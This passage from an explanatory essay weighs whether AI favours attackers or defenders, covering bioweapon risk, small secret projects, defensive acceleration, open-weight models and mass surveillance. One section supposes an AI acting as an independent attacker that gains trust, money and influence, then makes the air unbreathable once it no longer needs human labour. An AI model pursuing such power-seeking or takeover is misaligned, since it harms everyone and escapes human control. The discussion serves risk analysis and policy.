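The number of people with the motive can also change. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, while mass shootings became more common in the following two decades. No new technology explains the change, and murderers seem to have copied one another. Mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons might never spread in this way, but one widely reported success could raise the figure of 800 considerably.

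Besides skill, an attacker needs equipment and materials, though the controls on these can be weak. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

An AI system's refusal to help could be another barrier. Anthropic asks its model Claude to imagine many different users sending the same request, and to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. This matters because would-be attackers are presumably far more common among people who ask for help with a weapon than in the general population.

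Police may find inexperienced attackers easier to catch, since beginners make mistakes and leave traces when they look for supplies. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI could also help people evade surveillance. It argues that today's institutions are fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm, partly because the prospect of punishment deters people. If attackers were less likely to be caught, more people might attempt attacks.

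Barriers that work equally well before and after AI reduce both numbers in the table, but AI still increases the number of attackers a thousandfold. To keep the number of attackers at the original 0.008, new barriers would have to stop 99.9% of the people AI had made capable of attacking.

Eight capable attackers would not necessarily cause eight catastrophes. If each had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, there would be about one attack every 12 years, and most might kill far fewer people than Bostrom's threshold requires.

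### Projects that few people would join

The illustration treats attackers as individuals, but some weapons take a large organisation to build. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts argue that AI would make such projects easier to staff:

1. Until now, large projects have required the labour of many people.
2. This holds back projects that most people would not work on. It is an even greater obstacle to projects that others would try to stop, such as highly destructive or illegal ones.
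3. Projects to cause great destruction, such as genocide, face both problems.
4. AI will let large projects go ahead with very little human labour, and therefore with the cooperation of very few people.
5. AI will thus make it easier to carry out a project to destroy the world, and so raise the chance that one succeeds.

This difference favours attackers because vaccine developers have never had much trouble finding willing colleagues. Suppose a secret weapons project needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to the police. The chance that nobody reports it is about 8%. If AI reduced the staff to five, that chance would be about 77%.

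AI Impacts also points out that the argument identifies an effect but not its strength. If each person had only a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, 50 people would keep the secret 95% of the time even without AI, so AI would make little difference.

History suggests that needing helpers has not restrained governments much. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Governments that committed genocide found enough people who were willing to take part or too frightened to refuse. A terrorist group has less money and cannot rely on official secrecy, so it probably depends more on finding people who share its aims.

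Even governments face some of this restraint. Amodei thinks that autocrats today are limited by what people are willing to do on their orders, and that AI would remove this limit. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force without the cooperation of soldiers. The direct danger is tyranny rather than mass death, but a ruler who did not need soldiers could also start a war that soldiers might have refused to fight.

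AI systems could refuse too. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. The passage, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The company that supplies the AI can also refuse. In March 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, according to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026).

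Refusal by AI is less reliable than refusal by people in one respect. Fifty employees would each decide fairly independently whether to object to a project, while 50 copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. If the model refuses, the project loses all its workers at once, but if someone finds a way round its objections, every copy cooperates. *Misalignment or misuse?* adds that users might manipulate a well-behaved system into causing harm, and that its designers could retrain it to serve malevolent goals. Refusal therefore protects better against ordinary users than against the people who control the training.

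### AI as an independent attacker

Unlike a printing press, an AI system might attack people without anyone telling it to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts tools, such as hammers, with AI agents that can pursue their own goals. It also warns that some people might deliberately release dangerous agents, out of malice or because they believe AI should replace humanity.

Such an agent would not need an army at first. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) suggests that it could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people and other AI systems. It might also gain influence without seeking it, because companies and armed forces that checked every AI decision could lose out to rivals that did not.

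Tabarrok's explanation for the stability of past conflicts is that every attacker also has to defend itself. Cullen O'Keefe suggests that an AI attacker might not have to, because people have weaknesses that machines do not share. His example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need sealed buildings with their own air supply to survive, and most would probably die, but the AI might be in little danger. It would also have no reason to keep the world habitable. It might also prevent people from turning its weapons against it by keeping them secret, designing them so that people could not operate them, or winning before anyone had time to copy them.

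As O'Keefe himself states, this depends on the AI no longer needing human labour. Today people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres, so an AI that killed them would soon stop working. Robots would first have to be able to do all of this. Other AI systems could also be an obstacle, because they would have none of the human weaknesses and might have different goals.

If those conditions were met, almost none of the restraints that now keep attacks rare would apply to an AI attacker, and the number of people who want mass destruction would no longer limit the danger. Faster research could worsen the danger from an AI with harmful goals, but that danger is separate from the one in the argument from acceleration.

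### What defenders would gain

AI could help defenders detect attacks, police would-be attackers, coordinate their responses and pay for protection. Earlier detection would limit the damage from a pathogen or a computer intrusion.

Finding the attackers themselves is harder because there are so few of them. Suppose software could identify 99% of the 800 people in the earlier illustration and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would find 792 of them, along with about 80 million innocent people. If police applied the same test only to 100,000 people who had bought sensitive equipment, it would wrongly flag about 1,000, few enough to investigate. AI is therefore more useful for examining suspicious behaviour than for searching the whole population.

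Searching the whole population for terrorists would also be dangerous, because a government could use the same system to find every dissident. Amodei fears that a government could use powerful AI to read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it.

AI might improve coordination by helping governments share warnings, compare plans or check whether others were keeping an agreement. Governments would still have to want an agreement, and one that distrusted its rival might distrust the rival's AI too.

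Larger budgets are a more dependable benefit. If AI doubled the size of the economy, a defence that now costs 2% of income would cost 1%, provided its price did not rise. Society could then afford some defences that it cannot afford today, which would weaken premise 2. Defenders also have far more money and computing power than any terrorist group, and AI could increase that lead.

How much the lead helps defenders depends on what the attacker wants. Amodei points out that someone trying to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the main concern. Weak actors can still cause destruction if it is much easier to cause than to prevent. A rich and well-organised society is therefore well placed to stop a small group from taking over, but its wealth and organisation may not stop that group from releasing a pathogen.

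Two differences give the argument from acceleration its strongest support. AI would spread expertise to people who lack it, and it would reduce the need for willing helpers. Both weaken restraints that have held back attackers much more than defenders. AI is also easy to copy, which adds to the danger by making the spread of expertise hard to reverse. Its breadth and speed make it a more powerful accelerator than earlier technologies, but they favour attackers only where something else delays the defence.

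Even expertise and labour matter only when a shortage of them prevents an attack. They matter a great deal for pathogens, where materials are comparatively easy to get, but much less for nuclear weapons, because fissile material would still be scarce.

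## Whether deliberate choices can make defence win

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on decisions people have yet to make. Governments and companies could build defences before the weapons arrive, give defenders the best AI systems first, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, or watch people closely enough to stop attacks. If these measures can shift the balance far enough towards defence, AI does not inherently favour attackers. But each works only under certain conditions, and some would create dangers of their own.

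### Building defences first

Bostrom's principle of differential technology development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can work even if nobody gives up a technology forever. Suppose an easily made pathogen will become feasible in ten years and an adequate defence will be ready in twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. Delaying the pathogen by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year would close that gap.

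Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and updated it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He opposes a general slowdown because whoever secretly kept going would get ahead. He also wants defences that work without a trusted central authority, in case that authority turns out to be dangerous.

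Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Air filters already remove much of the virus from buildings, and pocket air testers can detect it soon after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months. Partial cooperation could be enough because the filters already prevent so many infections. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others and filters prevented 60% of those infections, masks and isolation would have to prevent only about half of the rest.

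Someone has to pay for such defences years in advance. Nielsen points out that markets supply safety well when customers quickly notice its absence. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, and crashes are extremely expensive for the companies involved. Markets do worse when other people bear the harm. A building owner who installs better air filters pays the full cost, though the filters also protect visitors and everyone those visitors would have infected.

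Buterin suggests making owners legally liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company with poor computer security would then have to pay for some of the harm to others, which would give large companies a strong incentive to improve their security. A small water company would have a much weaker incentive, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe.

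Another objection is that a defensive tool can provoke a rival, as missile defences can, or move the danger elsewhere. Countryland's walls, for example, freed Stateground to use its biological weapons. The objection is strongest for defences that protect one side from the consequences of attacking, as a secret vaccine stockpile could. A vaccine shared with rivals would not give one side this protection, and cleaner air and better-maintained software are also unlikely to provoke anyone.

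Time is a more general problem. Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received came from people who expect AI to match human abilities within about three years and far exceed them three years later. Six years is very little time to refit the world's buildings. If progress is slower, the defensive effort has to be sustained for longer. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that his approach relies on a culture in which technologists build only protective tools and admire others who do the same. That culture would have to survive for generations, even though incentives might work against it.

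Even excellent defensive research might not be enough, because building defences first works only against dangers that have a defence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) considers "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technologies people had. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds this implausible, but if it were possible, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it.

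### Fire as a precedent

Nielsen's comparison with fire shows how a society can respond to a danger that anyone can cause. Rich countries have made their surroundings safer while placing few restrictions on matches.

Fire safety is expensive. By 2014, fire was costing the United States $300 billion or more a year, which was nearly $1,000 per person, or about 1.7% of GDP. Nielsen takes the figure from a study that counts losses as well as prevention, so spending on safety alone was somewhat lower. The American example still shows that a society can spend heavily on protection, year after year, without treating everyone who owns matches as a suspect.

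The comparison with fire is less encouraging about how societies learn. London rebuilt largely in brick and stone after the fire of 1666, and many later fire-safety rules also followed disasters. People could learn this way because each fire destroyed only a building or part of a city, leaving plenty of survivors to write better rules. A catastrophe in Bostrom's sense would kill more than a billion people or bring a decade of economic collapse, so defences against one have to work without much trial and error.

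Governments also regulate some sources of fire. Since 1994 the United States has required most cigarette lighters to be child-resistant, which prevents accidents but does not stop arsonists. Safeguards on AI systems may likewise stop careless or unskilled users while doing little against determined experts, so they can be worthwhile even if the main protection has to come from elsewhere.

### Giving defenders a head start

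The companies that spend most on AI usually develop new capabilities first, which gives defenders a chance to prepare before everyone else has them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this lead can persist even as AI gets cheaper. Better chips and algorithms have two effects:

- **Access effect.** Reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it.
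- **Performance effect.** A given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

The price of computing power on AI chips halved about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The table applies them to a model that initially costs $100 million to train.

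| Years later | Cost of training an equally good model | What $100 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | $620,000 | $16 billion |
| 6 | $49,000 | $205 billion |

After six years a small group could afford the original model, but a company still spending $100 million would have 2,048 times as much effective computing for training. This would not make its model 2,048 times as good, since each improvement usually takes more computing than the last. The rates also come from particular periods and tasks, and may not hold for others. But the table shows how a capability can become widely available while the leaders stay ahead.

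Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they could secure critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to recover from attacks. Many of these measures do not need AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls for more such adaptation, alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do.

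Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing openly available models, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. The later laboratory trial in which novices gained little from AI is not a reason to stop preparing, because the buffer is meant for preparing before AI helps novices enough to succeed.

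Companies began staging access in this way in 2026. In September, OpenAI started releasing its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access and relax its cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Staged access can help defenders if the people who maintain important software are among the first to get the full capabilities. But it may leave out the small hospitals and water companies that most need help, unless someone else uses the model on their behalf.

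The buffer in computer security may be short, given the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for open-weight models. If attackers got the necessary AI six months after defenders, the 11.4-month exposure window in the earlier example would shrink by more than half, to 5.4 months. Closing the window completely would take a head start of nearly a year.

### When the stronger model is not enough

A head start does little for defenders if their stronger model cannot find a defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a somewhat weaker system. The cure may be much harder to design than the agent, or may not exist.

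The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Computers could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a far better model would hardly improve on that. If designing a certain weapon had a similar ceiling, attackers would eventually reach it and defenders could not do much better. Defenders could still run more copies of their models, which would help them search a million programs for flaws but would not help if there was nothing useful to find.

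Some defences depend on what an AI system is allowed to do as well as on how capable it is. To stop a fast cyberattack, it may need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation could require reading their private messages. Pilz and his co-authors warn that governments may find such defences too invasive to allow.

Toner acknowledges that her approach could also fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and a conflict between major powers. She still prefers using the buffers over trying to control access indefinitely.

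A head start may have some value even if no one finds a defence. If a leading developer's best models searched for a defence and failed, that would suggest, but not prove, that the capability was too dangerous to release. Governments would then have some time to restrict it.

### Restricting capabilities and the dispute over open weights

The obvious way to restrict a dangerous capability is to keep the models that have it away from attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this as a defence against terrorists. Their plan includes tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

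Toner objects that a terrorist needs a fixed level of capability rather than the best model in the world. Controls on large computing centres can limit who builds the best models, but as costs fall, ordinary computers become enough to reach the fixed level. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

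Real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Even so, they required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI chips are a bottleneck for training the largest models, but a much weaker one for running existing models.

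Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download them and change how they behave. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when someone runs a capable model on local hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. A company can block a user it notices making dangerous requests to its online service, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

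Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute, shows how hard it is to build in lasting safeguards. Its developers trained it on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, it is very bad at generating human viruses. But Nielsen thinks someone could almost certainly restore the missing ability quickly with extra training, because the developers released the model and its training code. Gene therapy researchers would also have a legitimate reason to do so, since they use modified viruses to deliver treatments.

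Supporters of open models have good arguments too. Outside researchers can examine an open model for faults its developer has missed or concealed. A hospital can use one to check its own software without sending sensitive data to another company. Open models also prevent a few companies or governments from deciding who may use AI. If restrictions would fail within a few years anyway, they would reduce freedom and add little lasting safety.

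The last point is a strong argument against permanent restrictions but a weak one against delays. A developer that holds back a model for six months can still release it if it turns out to be safe, but cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it. During the delay, it can give vetted researchers controlled access, which preserves some of the benefits of outside scrutiny. The right length of delay depends on the field. Releasing a model that finds software flaws helps many defenders repair their own systems, while far fewer people need a model that can design human viruses. The value of any delay still depends on rivals waiting too.

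Rules can also go out of date quickly. A proposed Californian law, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin considers this threshold fragile because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model for about $6 million, and because developers were starting to shift computing power from training models to running them.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would prefer a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one country's chips over another's.

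Such a pause could buy time for slow work such as installing filters and replacing old equipment, but it would also stop defenders from using most of their AI. It would help most if defenders already knew what to build and just needed time, and least if they were relying on AI to work that out. Another difficulty is that governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and Buterin thinks armed forces are among the most likely to cause an AI disaster.

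### Surveillance and central authority

If anyone could make a catastrophic weapon from ordinary materials, neither a head start nor control of a few supplies would be enough to stop every attacker. For such a world, Bostrom considers a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world GDP.

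Bostrom thinks some dangers would also require strong global governance, because one country that refused to join could give attackers a safe place to work. A world authority could in theory also stop states from attacking one another. He argues that the possibility of a devastating technology is a reason to build both systems, to be weighed against the reasons not to, but he does not claim that the world should build either.

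The main objection is that concentrated power could itself be catastrophic. A government that sees everything its citizens do can crush any opposition, and if it controls the whole world, no outside power can resist it. Some governments have already killed far more people than any terrorist group has. The famine that followed Mao's economic policies in China, for example, killed tens of millions. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone replace it.

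Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year without mass surveillance, and that surveillance would cut it to 0.1% but add a 0.5% yearly risk of lasting tyranny. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe without surveillance would be about 39%, while the chance of catastrophe or tyranny with surveillance would be about 45%. If surveillance added only a 0.1% yearly risk of tyranny, the combined chance would fall to about 18%. Evidence that surveillance would prevent attacks is therefore not enough to justify it, because the added risk of tyranny also matters and nobody knows the real figures.

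Buterin adds that even well-meaning authorities make mistakes, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. In a centralised system, such an error can affect everyone at once. But he accepts that free societies do badly when attack is easy. He expects this usually to lead to general conflict, then rule by the strongest. His alternative to central control therefore depends on finding affordable defences against every catastrophic weapon that becomes easy to make. If even one such weapon has no affordable defence, his approach faces the problem that Bostrom's panopticon is meant to solve.

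More limited forms of surveillance may avoid some of this conflict. Nielsen notes that monitoring is already important in preventing fires, plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons. He wants technical limits on what the people doing the monitoring can learn. For example, cryptography could let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of the order. Similar methods could let inspectors confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system that protects people in this way.

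Targeted checks work best when an attacker has to buy something unusual or use equipment that few people own. Many biological attacks would probably require synthetic DNA, so checking orders for it could stop some of them while barely restricting anyone's freedom. Checking orders would not help against a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery, because none of those is an unusual purchase.
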